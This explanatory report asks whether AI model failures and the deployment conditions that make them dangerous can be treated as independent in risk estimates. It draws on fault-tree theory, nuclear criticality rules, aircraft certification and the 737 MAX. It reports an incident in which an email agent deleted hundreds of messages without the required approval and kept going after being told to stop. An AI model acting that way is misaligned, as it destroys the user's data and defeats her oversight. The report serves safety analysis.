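# Whether AI Model Failures and Deployment Hazards Can Be Treated as Independent in Safety Analysis

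## What independence means for a model failure and its setting

Serious accidents often require a part to fail in a setting where nothing catches the failure. An analyst who has a small probability for the failure and another for the setting will often multiply them, which gives a much smaller probability. For an AI system, the argument is that the model rarely errs and the conditions in which an error would do serious harm are also rare, so the combination must be rarer still. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the error and the conditions are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other.

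Summer Yue, a director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta, ran into the problem with her own email in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a language model that takes actions through software tools). According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox. On her real inbox, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages without asking and continued after she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and killed the program.

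Yue blamed the size of the inbox, which she said triggered compaction and made the agent lose her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that compaction compresses the record of a long session once it fills the space the model can work with. Yue wasn't sure her explanation was complete, because she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand and thought she might have missed one. If she is right, her weeks of practice showed how often the agent erred when little was at stake, but not how often it would err in the real inbox, where a mistake could do more harm and the inbox's size caused one.

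### Failures, hazards and the AND gate

In engineering, a hazard is usually a condition that can lead to harm, and a failure is a part not doing what it should. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) separates failures from the wider class of faults. A relay has failed if it stays open when voltage reaches it. If it closes at the wrong time because an upstream device misbehaved, the circuit is in a faulty state but the relay has not failed. The same distinction is needed for AI agents, since an agent can carry out a mistaken command perfectly.

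A *model failure* is an output or action of the AI model that violates what the safety analysis requires of it. Yue's agent had to wait for approval and didn't, so the deletions count as a model failure even if the compaction step was mostly to blame. A *context hazard* is a condition of the place of use that lets a model failure do serious harm, such as an open network, a missing check or an inattentive supervisor. Yue's agent had permission to delete real mail, and no software outside the model blocked deletions she hadn't approved. The *joint event* is a model failure and a context hazard present together, the worst case that the analysis must keep rare. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) combines much the same two conditions in one definition: a safety-related failure occurs when the model gives an erroneous output and the next processing step doesn't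 compensate enough to prevent an unsafe action.

Engineers draw such combinations as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes through logic gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the inputs occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. In one of NASA's examples of an AND gate, a circuit loses power only if two fuel cells and a battery have all failed. NASA also describes the INHIBIT gate, a special case of the AND gate in which an event has its effect only under some enabling condition, as when a chemical reaction needs a catalyst. A model failure that does serious harm only when a context hazard is present has this form.

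Write F for the model failure and C for the context hazard. The probability at the gate is

P(F and C) = P(C) × P(F given C)

where P(F given C) is the probability of a model failure in just those cases where the hazard is present. Under independence P(F given C) equals P(F), and the simple product P(F) × P(C) is correct. Without independence, NASA warns, the true figure may be "significantly greater" than the product, and in the extreme case where one event always brings the other with it, the joint probability equals that of the first event alone.

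The theory has never been in doubt, but practice is looser. The same handbook's formula for evaluating a whole tree multiplies the plain probabilities of the basic events, not conditional ones, so the result leaves out any dependence the analyst hasn't put into the tree by hand. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) describes assuming independence and known failure rates as the most common way of doing the calculation. It also reports that when earlier work relaxed both assumptions for a textbook pressure tank, the standard method turned out to have underestimated the probability of failure. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls the independence assumption "routinely stated and rarely tested" for systems built from several AI agents.

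A single number captures the size of the error. The *dependence multiplier* is the true probability of the joint event divided by the product of the two separate probabilities:

M = P(F and C) / (P(F) × P(C)) = P(F given C) / P(F)

The right-hand side is how many times more likely the model is to fail where failure is dangerous than it is to fail overall. M equals 1 when failure and hazard are independent, is above 1 when the model is more likely to fail where the hazard is present, and is below 1 when it is less likely to fail there.

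M also has a maximum, because F and C can't occur together more often than the rarer of the two occurs (the upper Fréchet–Hoeffding bound). Suppose we know only that each has a probability of 1 in 100. The joint probability could then be 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, 1 in 100 if they always occur together, which makes M 100, or zero if they never coincide.

Assuming independence can underestimate the joint probability by a larger factor when the events are rarer. If each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, independence gives a joint probability of 1 in a million, while full overlap gives 1 in 1,000, so the estimate could be a thousand times too low. Without assuming anything about dependence, an analyst can conclude only that the joint probability is no higher than the smaller of the two individual probabilities. That bound is safe but often useless in practice. Bhardwaj and colleagues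 likewise find that assumption-free bounds for chains of AI agents are frequently vacuous.

### Three routes to dependence

A **shared cause**, which engineers call a "common cause", is one event, error or condition that can produce both the model failure and the context hazard. For example, a botched software update could garble an agent's instructions and also switch off its approval screen. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a safety analysis tool that can model common causes, and gives the example of an engine burst whose debris disables several parts of an aircraft at once. The analyst names the common cause and the faults it can trigger, together or in a cascade, and the tool works out the consequences. The tool treats all other faults as independent, so its result leaves out any shared cause the analyst didn't think of.

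NASA gives an example in which a small fraction of shared failures makes the estimate based on independence far too low. Three redundant parts each fail with probability 1 in 1,000, and the system goes down only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is 1 in a billion. If 1% of the failures come from something that hits all three parts, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed, the probability is 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Even if only 1 in 1,000 failures is shared, the probability is still a thousand times higher than it would be under independence.

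In a **context-triggered failure**, the condition that makes a model failure dangerous also causes it, as the large real inbox did for Yue's agent. NASA has an older, closely related term, "secondary" failure, for a failure in an environment for which the part was never qualified, such as a tank rupturing above its design pressure. According to the handbook, analysts may leave out secondary failures because they tacitly assume that design conditions hold, and many fault trees have omitted such fault categories by accident. Anyone who tests an agent only on a practice inbox and then uses that error rate everywhere makes the same assumption.

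**Model-made hazard.** The model's own behaviour can create or worsen the context hazard. An agent that misreads a request to free up disk space might delete the backups and then the originals, leaving no copy to restore.

NASA has a version of the AND gate that fits both of these last cases. It splits the gate into two branches. In the first, A occurs and then B occurs "given the occurrence of A", and in the second the order is reversed. If A is the hazard and B is the model failure, the first branch covers context-triggered failures and the second covers model-made hazards. The branches need different probabilities because the event that comes first may change the conditions under which the other arises.

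A model's good behaviour can also create a hazard gradually, as users come to trust it and supervise it less closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, though it notes that manual approval is the default and some of the shift may come from users setting the product up to their preferences. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, but differently.

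That kind of trust raises the multiplier M if errors are more likely when supervision is relaxed. For example, an agent may earn relaxed supervision on easy work and then move to harder work, so its failures fall disproportionately where the check is missing. If the work stays equally hard throughout, relaxed supervision raises P(C) but leaves P(F given C) equal to P(F), so M stays at 1. The joint event still becomes more common, but the simple product P(F) × P(C) accounts for the increase.

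Real cases don't always fit cleanly into one of the three categories. Yue's instruction to wait was both the requirement on her agent and the only check on it, so both were lost when compaction removed the instruction, and one could reasonably classify the incident as shared cause. The labels matter less than the remedy they suggest. An approval step enforced by software outside the model would not have depended on what survived compaction.

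### How averaging over situations creates dependence

A model failure (F) and a context hazard (C) can be dependent across all use even if they are independent within each situation, because their probabilities can vary between situations. Suppose that in a given situation F has probability f, C has probability c, and the two are independent. The probability of both in that situation is f × c. Across all use, it is the average of f × c, weighted by how often each situation occurs, which generally differs from the average of f times the average of c.

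Covariance measures the difference. Let f̄ and c̄ be the averages of f and c. The covariance is the average of (f − f̄) × (c − c̄), which is positive when f and c tend to be high in the same situations. Multiplying out the brackets leaves the average of f × c minus f̄ × c̄, and so

P(F and C) = f̄ × c̄ + Cov(f, c)

Dividing by f̄ × c̄ gives the multiplier: M = 1 + Cov(f, c) / (f̄ × c̄).

Take an assistant that spends 90% of its time in ordinary situations and 10% in hard ones. The figures are invented.

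| Situation | Share of use | f | c | f × c | Share × f × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, and the average hazard rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. Their product is about 0.00017, or 1 in 5,800. The true joint probability is the sum of the last column, about 0.0010, or 1 in 990. The difference, about 0.00084, is the covariance, and the multiplier is about 6. Both averages are accurate, but multiplying them causes the error. About 99% of the joint events come from the hard tenth of use.

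The dependence can also be negative, in which case the simple product overstates the risk. If supervisors concentrate on the hard situations, so that c is 0.002 there and 0.03 in the ordinary ones, the average hazard rate hardly changes (0.027) but the multiplier drops to about 0.2. Whether the checks on an AI system get stronger or weaker as its work gets harder is therefore an empirical question.

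In Anthropic's data on actions that agents took through its public programming interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, against 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence. Using the shares without human involvement, 0.13 and 0.33, as the two values of c in the example above, and keeping the invented failure rates and shares, gives a multiplier of about 2. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic didn't report how often the agents failed at each level of complexity. The percentages are also uncertain, because Claude classified the actions and some customers may review the work at a later stage that Anthropic can't observe. Still, if agents fail more on complex tasks, which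 seems likely, human involvement is missing more often where failures are more likely. Anthropic cautions that its reassuring averages, such as a human apparently in the loop for 73% of actions, can obscure the deployments where risk and autonomy are greatest.

The obvious solution is to multiply the probabilities within each situation and then add the results. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) does the equivalent for fault trees that share components. It fixes the state of each shared component, computes every tree's probability for each combination of states, and treats the trees as independent within a combination. This works as long as the analyst has fixed all the sources of dependence.

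That condition is hard to meet in machine learning because nobody has a full list of what makes a situation hard for a model. If the hard tenth of the example is split into two equal halves, one with f = 0.09 and c = 0.35 and the other with f = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the averages for the hard situations stay the same, but the joint probability rises to about 0.0016 and the multiplier to about 9. An analyst who sorted situations only into "ordinary" and "hard" and multiplied within each group would still underestimate the joint probability.

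The shares are also uncertain. Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise how often each kind of input will occur in something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate depends on an unknown mix of harmless inputs and inputs that trigger errors. In the two-row example, a test set with 1% hard situations instead of 10% would give an average failure rate of about 0.0015, a quarter of its true value in use, and a joint probability of about a ninth of its true value. The multiplier in that test set would be about 6, much as before, so the joint probability would be too low even with a correct estimate of dependence.

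### Separation and independent review

Independence here means that P(F given C) equals P(F). Engineers also use the word informally for arrangements they hope will achieve this, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Physical separation is one such arrangement. A company might run the model on one machine and the approval service on another, so that the second keeps working if the first crashes. But if an administrator copies a wrong setting to both machines, both will fail. Distance would not protect against several of the common causes on NASA's list, such as a design flaw that identical parts share, or check valves installed backwards and not tested afterwards. Conversely, two parts in the same box can be statistically independent if nothing that disturbs one also disturbs the other.

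Independence is also hard to establish for reviewers. An "independent" reviewer usually means one who did not do the work, but such a reviewer can still make the same mistakes as whoever did. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that when one AI agent checks another's writing, the reviewer is very often the same model with a different prompt, and it has the same blind spots. A human from another department who reads only the agent's own summary has a similar problem, because they cannot see errors that the summary leaves out.

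Designers still have good reason to use separation and outside review, as the nuclear industry does in fuel plants, where the rule is that no single unlikely change should be enough to cause an accident. These measures have produced independence in a particular AI system only if P(F given C) equals P(F). Because both events are rare, testing this directly takes a very large number of trials.

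## The two-change rule in nuclear fuel plants

Designers of nuclear fuel plants can't wait for enough accidents to measure how often two safeguards fail together, so they follow a rule that doesn't require that measurement. The rule is meant to prevent a criticality accident, in which enough uranium or plutonium comes together, in the wrong shape or with too much water around it, to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction releases a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby.

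The rule is the *double contingency principle*, from the American standard ANSI/ANS-8.1. The US Department of Energy (DOE) quotes it in its *Guidelines for Preparing Criticality Safety Evaluations* (2007). Designers should leave enough margin that an accident would require at least two "unlikely, independent, and concurrent" changes in the process. Each such change is called a contingency. For example, a worker might load a vessel with twice the intended amount of uranium.

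The standard only recommends the rule, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial fuel plants, requires it for new facilities and processes. Many older plants have committed to it in their licences.

### Applying the rule

An analyst first shows that the material stays subcritical, meaning it can't sustain a chain reaction, during normal operation and its ordinary variations. The analyst then lists everything that could credibly go wrong. DOE advises analysts to watch the process, talk to the people who run it and use a structured method such as a fault tree.

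Each change on the list needs a definite size. DOE's *Review Guide for Criticality Safety Evaluations* (1999) gives the example of "overbatch", which is too vague because workers will sometimes overload a vessel slightly. "Double batching" is better if that is the largest overload that could credibly happen. The analyst can then check that a double batch stays subcritical, as it does in DOE's sample statement, where an accident would take a quadruple batch surrounded by water.

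Making the list has been the most important step. According to the standard, which DOE quotes, the few industrial criticality accidents resulted from conditions nobody had anticipated, and none resulted from a faulty calculation of the chain reaction.

The analyst must then show that each change is unlikely, which for DOE means that it is not expected more than once in the facility's lifetime. NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005) calls for objective evidence about the controls, such as their safety margin and the conditions they work in, rather than judgement alone. Lucky circumstances don't count. In one NRC example, a vault fails because it is safe only while it happens to hold little uranium, with no limit on how much workers may put there.

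Two changes are independent, in NRC's definition, if neither one causes the other or makes it more likely. In the notation of the previous section, the dependence multiplier M must not be above 1. The analyst also has to rule out any credible shared cause. In its plan for reviewing licence applications, NRC (2015) lists warning signs:

- One person carries out both safety actions.
- Two people carry them out but use the same equipment or procedure.
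- Two instruments share software or a power supply.
- Two devices stand close enough together for one fire or forklift to disable both.

An applicant can still argue that such controls are independent, but has to supply extra evidence that they won't fail together.

Two changes are "concurrent" if the effect of the first is still present when the second occurs, so the risk depends heavily on how long a fault goes unnoticed. Suppose two independent faults each occur once in 20 years on average, and each lasts for t years before someone fixes it. They will overlap about 2 × (1/20) × (1/20) × t = t/200 times a year. That is once in 200 years if faults last a year, and once in 73,000 years if they last a day. NRC therefore expects a plant to halt a process that has lost one of its two protections until workers restore that protection. Quick repair helps much less against a shared cause, which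 can produce both faults at once.

### Why two physical parameters are better than one

Whether uranium goes critical depends on several parameters, including its mass, its concentration, the shape of its container and the amount of water present. A plant could control mass twice, with two weighings, or control both mass and shape. The NRC prefers two different parameters because of "the inherent difficulty in preventing common-mode failures when controlling only one". A scale that reads low will make both weighings wrong, but it won't change the shape of the container.

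NRC's 2005 guidance includes a case where the commission accepts two controls on one parameter. Workers transfer uranium solution from a safely shaped vessel to an unsafely shaped one, and the only protection is that the solution is dilute. Two operators draw separate samples, and the laboratory analyses them by two different methods. A supervisor keeps the key to the pump, and a radiation detector on the pipe closes a valve if the concentration is too high. NRC notes that two samples alone would generally not be enough, because it is hard to make them completely independent.

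The two agencies disagree about whether controlling a single parameter can satisfy the rule. NRC allows it if at least two independent failures would still have to happen before an accident. DOE takes the intent of the standard to be control of two parameters. A process with only one controlled parameter therefore doesn't comply where an accident is credible, although DOE can approve an exception.

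The number of controls doesn't determine whether a process meets the rule either. In the NRC's examples, a single thick steel vessel of safe shape can satisfy the rule if it has no credible way to leak, corrode or bulge. Two controls are not enough if they leave another route to an accident open.

### What happens when nobody can show independence

Under DOE's 1999 guide, which DOE has since archived, a change that the analyst can't show to be unlikely and independent of the others "becomes part of the normal operating conditions". The analyst must assume that it will happen and still find two more unlikely changes that would have to occur before an accident could happen.

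The NRC reaches a similar result in a different way. Plants must stay subcritical under every credible abnormal condition. Under the 2005 guidance, an analyst needn't assume that several independent controls have all failed, but must include chains of related failures. If two controls are independent, the plant must stay subcritical when either one fails, but if they aren't, it must stay subcritical even when both fail.

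For hazards other than criticality, NRC accepts something less than perfect independence. It splits the probability that controls A and B both fail into two parts:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + P(shared failure)

An analyst may treat two controls as independent if the probability of a shared failure is at most one hundredth of the product of their individual failure probabilities, which keeps M at or below about 1.01. If each control fails with probability 1 in 1,000, the product is 1 in a million, so the probability of a shared failure can be at most 1 in 100 million. Few analysts will have data to support a number that low.

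Where the double contingency principle is legally required, the NRC doesn't allow even this approximation. Its inspection manual, *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (2020), tells inspectors that any credible common-mode failure means the plant hasn't met the principle.

The same treatment would be severe for an AI system. An analyst who couldn't show that model failures were independent of a hazard such as an open network would have to assume that the network was always open. The probability of the joint event would then be P(F given C), the model's failure rate with the hazard present, and the hazard's rarity would not lower the estimate. For the invented assistant in the previous section, P(F given C) is about 0.035, which is roughly 200 times the simple product and 34 times the true joint probability. The rule overstates the risk here, but it avoids relying on an independence claim that would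 have understated it sixfold.

### Why one broken instruction isn't an unlikely change

An administrative control is a rule that people have to follow, such as a limit on how many containers they may stack. According to DOE's 1999 guide, the failure of one such control generally doesn't count as a contingency. Over its lifetime, a plant should expect people to forget to sign checklists, put containers too close together and slightly overload vessels. By contrast, DOE generally accepts an earthquake, a flood or a fire that sets off the sprinklers as an unlikely event by itself.

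Two administrative failures might qualify as the two changes. In DOE's example, one worker signs that the valves are correctly set, and a different person who is at least as qualified checks them later. DOE says this combination would "probably" be valid.

NRC's 2015 plan gives less credit to checkers. Bad procedures, poor training or distractions that caused the first mistake can also affect the person checking, and people tend to check work less carefully than they do it. NRC therefore lets a plant count the check as making the original action more reliable, but not as a separate control. It also warns that one human error makes further errors more likely, so an analyst shouldn't assume a second overload by the same worker is as unlikely as the first.

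The NRC accepts some arrangements that rely only on people, provided they have a large margin. In one, two people must agree before any material enters a sealed work cabinet, and they would still have to exceed the mass limit several times over to cause an accident, which they would readily notice.

By these standards, Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent was a single administrative control. An analyst applying DOE's rule would have assumed from the start that the agent would sometimes ignore it.

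### How the rule relates to "highly unlikely"

NRC separately requires plants to make severe events, such as one that could expose a worker to more than 100 rem of radiation, highly unlikely or to limit their consequences. It does not automatically treat an accident as highly unlikely because it would take two unlikely changes to cause it.

When NRC was writing its current regulations, the industry asked it not to attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency. The commission instead wrote a specific criticality requirement that all processes stay subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions. NRC considers this stricter than the general requirement. Preventing a chain reaction also prevents the deaths it would cause, but a plant could make deaths highly unlikely by shielding its workers and still allow a chain reaction.

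Following the double contingency principle is one way to meet the subcriticality requirement, and thereby the "highly unlikely" requirement. It does so only if the plant formally designates and maintains the controls it relies on, the material stays subcritical with an adequate margin after either change, and the controls are reliable enough to make each change unlikely. The NRC introduced these conditions because some past uses of the principle had relied on weak controls, typically administrative ones.

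The word "unlikely" in this principle doesn't give analysts a probability to multiply. NRC points out that it predates the regulations' likelihood categories by decades and implies no quantitative standard. DOE similarly warns against declaring an accident not credible just because it would take three contingencies. Both agencies want an argument about how the particular process could fail, which counting safeguards doesn't provide.

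### Tokaimura

On 30 September 1999, three workers at the JCO company's plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing uranium solution for an experimental reactor. The uranium contained 18.8% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, whereas the plant usually handled uranium with 5% or less. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000) reconstructs what happened.

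Two limits should have protected the workers, one on mass and one on the shape of the container. The mass limit was 2.4 kg of uranium per batch, and the job needed seven batches. The solution was supposed to go into tall, narrow storage columns, where so many neutrons escape through the sides that a chain reaction can't keep going. But the columns were awkward to empty because the tap was only about 10 cm above the floor. The workers instead poured the solution into a precipitation vessel, which was 45 cm across and had a stirrer.

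They poured in four batches on the first day and two more the next morning. As they added the seventh, the solution went critical. The vessel then held about 16.6 kg of uranium, nearly seven times the batch limit, in roughly 45 litres of solution. The reaction continued for about 20 hours, and two of the three workers later died from the radiation.

Following either limit would have prevented the accident. The columns could have held all 45 litres safely, and the wide vessel had already held six batches without going critical, so a single batch in it would have been far from dangerous. The accident required both an unsafe vessel shape and too much uranium in the vessel, which appear to be two changes in two different parameters.

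One departure from procedure produced both changes. The workers chose the wide vessel so they could blend the whole job in it, which meant putting the batches together. An earlier departure was in the company's own procedure, which had workers dissolve the uranium in steel buckets instead of the licensed equipment, but Los Alamos considers the choice of vessel much more serious.

An analyst who gave each change a probability of 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure) and multiplied them would have underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly 1,000, because the decision to blend in the wide vessel also caused the second change. Controlling two physical parameters didn't make the changes independent, because both limits relied on the same people following the same procedure.

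Los Alamos also found that people at all levels of the company, and at the regulator, believed a criticality accident wasn't credible, so both reviewed the procedures and equipment inadequately. The double contingency principle puts the burden of proof on whoever claims independence. The analyst has to search for credible events that would defeat both protections and explain why none remains, and an inspector can reject the claim by naming one. At Tokaimura, the analyst's search would have had to include the workers' reasons for wanting a more convenient vessel.

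## System failures and bad conditions in aircraft certification

Aircraft regulators allow small probabilities to be multiplied, which the nuclear rule avoids. They allow this even for a failure and the bad weather that makes it dangerous, but they attach conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets these out in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. The circular describes one acceptable way, though not the only one, for a manufacturer to show that an airliner's systems are safe enough.

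On an aircraft, a system failure corresponds to the model failure, and bad weather, a fire or an overloaded crew corresponds to the context hazard. The FAA sets its limits on the two in combination, using the term *failure condition* for the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in it, given the phase of flight, the weather and any outside events. Failure conditions with more severe effects must be rarer.

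| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | So much work that the crew may not do it accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure of 1 in a billion per flight hour came from rough estimates. British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that system design caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of 1 in 10 million, which they later divided among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, leaving 1 in a billion for each. The FAA says that meeting the number isn't enough if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. Under a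 separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.

### Which conditions count as rare

Under paragraph 7.8 of the circular, which covers operating and environmental conditions, the analyst should usually assign a probability of 1 to any condition the manufacturer designed the aircraft to handle. The FAA's examples include flying on instruments and landing in the very low visibility of Category III weather. If a fault in the automatic landing system matters only in fog, the analyst therefore should not lower the estimated risk because fog is rare.

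The estimate then includes only the failure rate, as it does when a nuclear analyst can't show that a change is unlikely. It is still too low if the failure rate comes from good weather and the part fails more often in bad weather. The FAA therefore asks for service records from the same or a similar environment when such records exist.

Random conditions can have a lower probability. Appendix E of the circular lists figures that analysts may use without further justification, including these:

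| Condition | Accepted probability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary icing covered by the certification rules | 1 |
| Icing from unusually large supercooled drops | 1 in 100 per flight hour |
| The strongest gust or turbulence in the design rules | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| Fire in a cargo compartment | 3.5 in 100 million per flight hour |
| Air temperature below −70 °C | No accepted figure |

If a condition has no accepted probability, the analyst must use 1 or justify a lower value. Before combining any of these probabilities with a failure rate, the analyst should also make sure that the condition and the failure are independent, "or that any dependencies are properly accounted for".

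Some of the accepted figures are very uncertain. Appendix E puts the probability that an aircraft will need its stall warning on a given flight at 1 in 100 based on in-service observation, and at 4 in a million based on a later Dutch study. Choosing between them changes the final calculated probability by a factor of 2,500, while the FAA will tolerate a result that exceeds the catastrophic limit by a factor of about three.

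The FAA also restricts averaging, which can hide risk for the reasons given in the first section. Suppose a failure condition can occur only during landing and has a probability of 5 in a billion per flight. Averaging that probability over a ten-hour flight gives 0.5 in a billion per hour, which looks acceptable. The FAA instead has the analyst divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length, which gives 5 in a billion per hour, above the acceptable level.

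### A cargo fire as a worked example

Suppose a cargo fire is catastrophic if the aircraft's fire protection doesn't work. Fires occur at a rate of 3.5 in 100 million per flight hour. If q is the probability that the protection is out of action when a fire starts, the joint probability per flight hour is

3.5 × 10⁻⁸ × q

The combined probability stays below 1 in a billion as long as q is below 1/35, or about 3%. Because fire is so rare, a manufacturer could meet this limit with a very unreliable extinguisher. The FAA prevents this by requiring any single failure that disables such a system to meet the criteria for a major failure condition, which means its probability can be at most about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

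If such a failure could go unnoticed for up to 100 flight hours between checks, q would be at most 100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 1,000. The joint probability would then be at most 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour, nearly 30 times lower than the limit.

This result assumes that the fire and the extinguisher's failure are independent. A fire might burn through the extinguisher's wiring before anyone can use the extinguisher. If that happens in 1 fire in 10, the joint probability rises to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is above the limit, and the dependence multiplier M is about 100. The extinguisher's overall failure rate would hardly change, because fires are rare, and tests on an aircraft that wasn't on fire would not reveal the problem.

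### One failure in bad conditions

The cargo fire is something of an exception. Under paragraph 7.8, a single failure that becomes catastrophic in combination with an operating or environmental condition is "in general not acceptable". The analyst needn't assume the combination if the condition is extremely remote (about 1 in 10 million per flight hour or rarer) or falls outside the normal flight envelope. A cargo fire is rare enough to qualify. The FAA may accept other combinations case by case if the manufacturer justifies them.

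An aircraft safety analysis generally can't count the rarity of the strongest design gust toward meeting the probability limit for catastrophic failures. For example, a hypothetical failure might occur once in 100,000 flight hours and be catastrophic only in such a gust. Multiplying the probabilities of the failure and the gust gives 1 in 10 billion for a one-hour flight, a tenth of the limit, but the FAA would generally still reject the design.

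One reason to accept this strictness is that it limits how much a wrong assumption of independence can understate the risk. If the failure always occurred when a gust did, the true joint probability would be 1 in 100,000, which is 100,000 times the product of the two probabilities. For a cargo fire, the joint probability couldn't exceed 3.5 in 100 million even with complete dependence.

### Failures that count as one

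Paragraph 7.3, on combinations of failures, defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent of each other. Since no single failure may cause a catastrophe, a manufacturer that can't show independence can't make up for it by putting a larger number into the calculation.

For example, suppose two computers each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, and losing both on the same flight would be catastrophic. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1 in 10 billion chance of losing both on a one-hour flight. But if both computers draw power from one supply, its failure disables both, and the FAA treats their loss as a single failure. The design is unacceptable even if the supply is very reliable. The manufacturer would have to separate the power supplies or change the design so that the aircraft could survive losing both computers.

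The rule also requires that no common cause defeat both a part and the protection that contains the effects of its failure. The FAA's example is an intermittent short circuit in a monitored signal path, which can prevent the monitor from detecting the fault.

A manufacturer can avoid the rule only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not happen. The FAA doesn't allow probabilities in that argument. The burden of proof is the same as under the double contingency principle, but in aircraft certification the manufacturer can still multiply probabilities after meeting it.

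### Three checks for independence

The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and describes three studies for testing it, each starting from a different source of trouble. The examples below are illustrations.

**Zonal safety analysis** examines the aircraft one area at a time for ways that the placement, installation or maintenance of equipment could make one system interfere with another. An installer might run the wires for a pump and its backup through the same clamp. The wires are separate on the circuit diagram, but if the clamp wears through their insulation, both pumps can stop.

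In a *particular risk analysis*, the analyst starts with an event outside the systems, such as a bird strike, lightning or a burst tyre, and follows its effects. Fragments of a tyre might cut two hydraulic lines that supply separate braking systems, even if the lines aren't close together.

In *common mode analysis*, engineers look for errors that could cause all the events a calculation has combined. For example, if two teams program two computers from the same faulty specification, both programs would make the same mistake, however far apart the computers are.

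These studies can find a dependence that the fault tree omits, but they don't measure M and can still miss a cause that nobody thought of.

If a manufacturer can't validate an assumption that the safety case depends on, the FAA asks it to make the analysis or design more conservative, or to show that the uncertainty doesn't affect the conclusion. In the cargo example, suppose tests show only that a fire disables its own extinguisher at most 1 time in 100. The joint probability is then below 4 in 10 billion, so the design passes without a more exact figure. If the tests can't rule out 1 in 10, the manufacturer needs a better design, such as a second set of wires on a different route.

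The manufacturer of a new kind of system can begin with a conservative design and relax it as service data come in, for example by having the system checked less often. This would be harder with an AI model, because a new version may fail in different situations from the version that produced the data.

### The sensor signal in the 737 MAX

Boeing assessed the 737 MAX under the circular's 1988 predecessor. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of two sensors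 could activate it. If the pilots corrected the trim and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assessment after two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both aircraft, the left sensor gave a falsely high reading shortly after take-off. The reading was about 20 degrees higher than the right sensor's on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight.

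The false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down. The same reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The Lion Air pilots received more than 20 nose-down commands over about six minutes. They countered most of them but did not fully counter the last few.

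In this report's terms, the false reading was a shared cause of the dangerous command and the context hazard, a crew too busy with other warnings to respond as Boeing expected. Like the relay in the first section, MCAS responded as designed to a false input, so it had not failed in NASA's strict sense. The FAA's 2024 list of common causes includes the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems.

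### The crew response that Boeing assumed

Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it with normal control movements and trim away the extra force immediately. It also assumed they would follow memorised procedures. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. According to ThePrint, one underlying assumption was that pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more.

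A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before the crash. They landed safely, but took 3 minutes 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and stop MCAS. The NTSB found that none of the crews on this flight and the two accident flights had responded as Boeing assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate reliably how often crews would respond late, but the assessment had in effect put that probability at zero.

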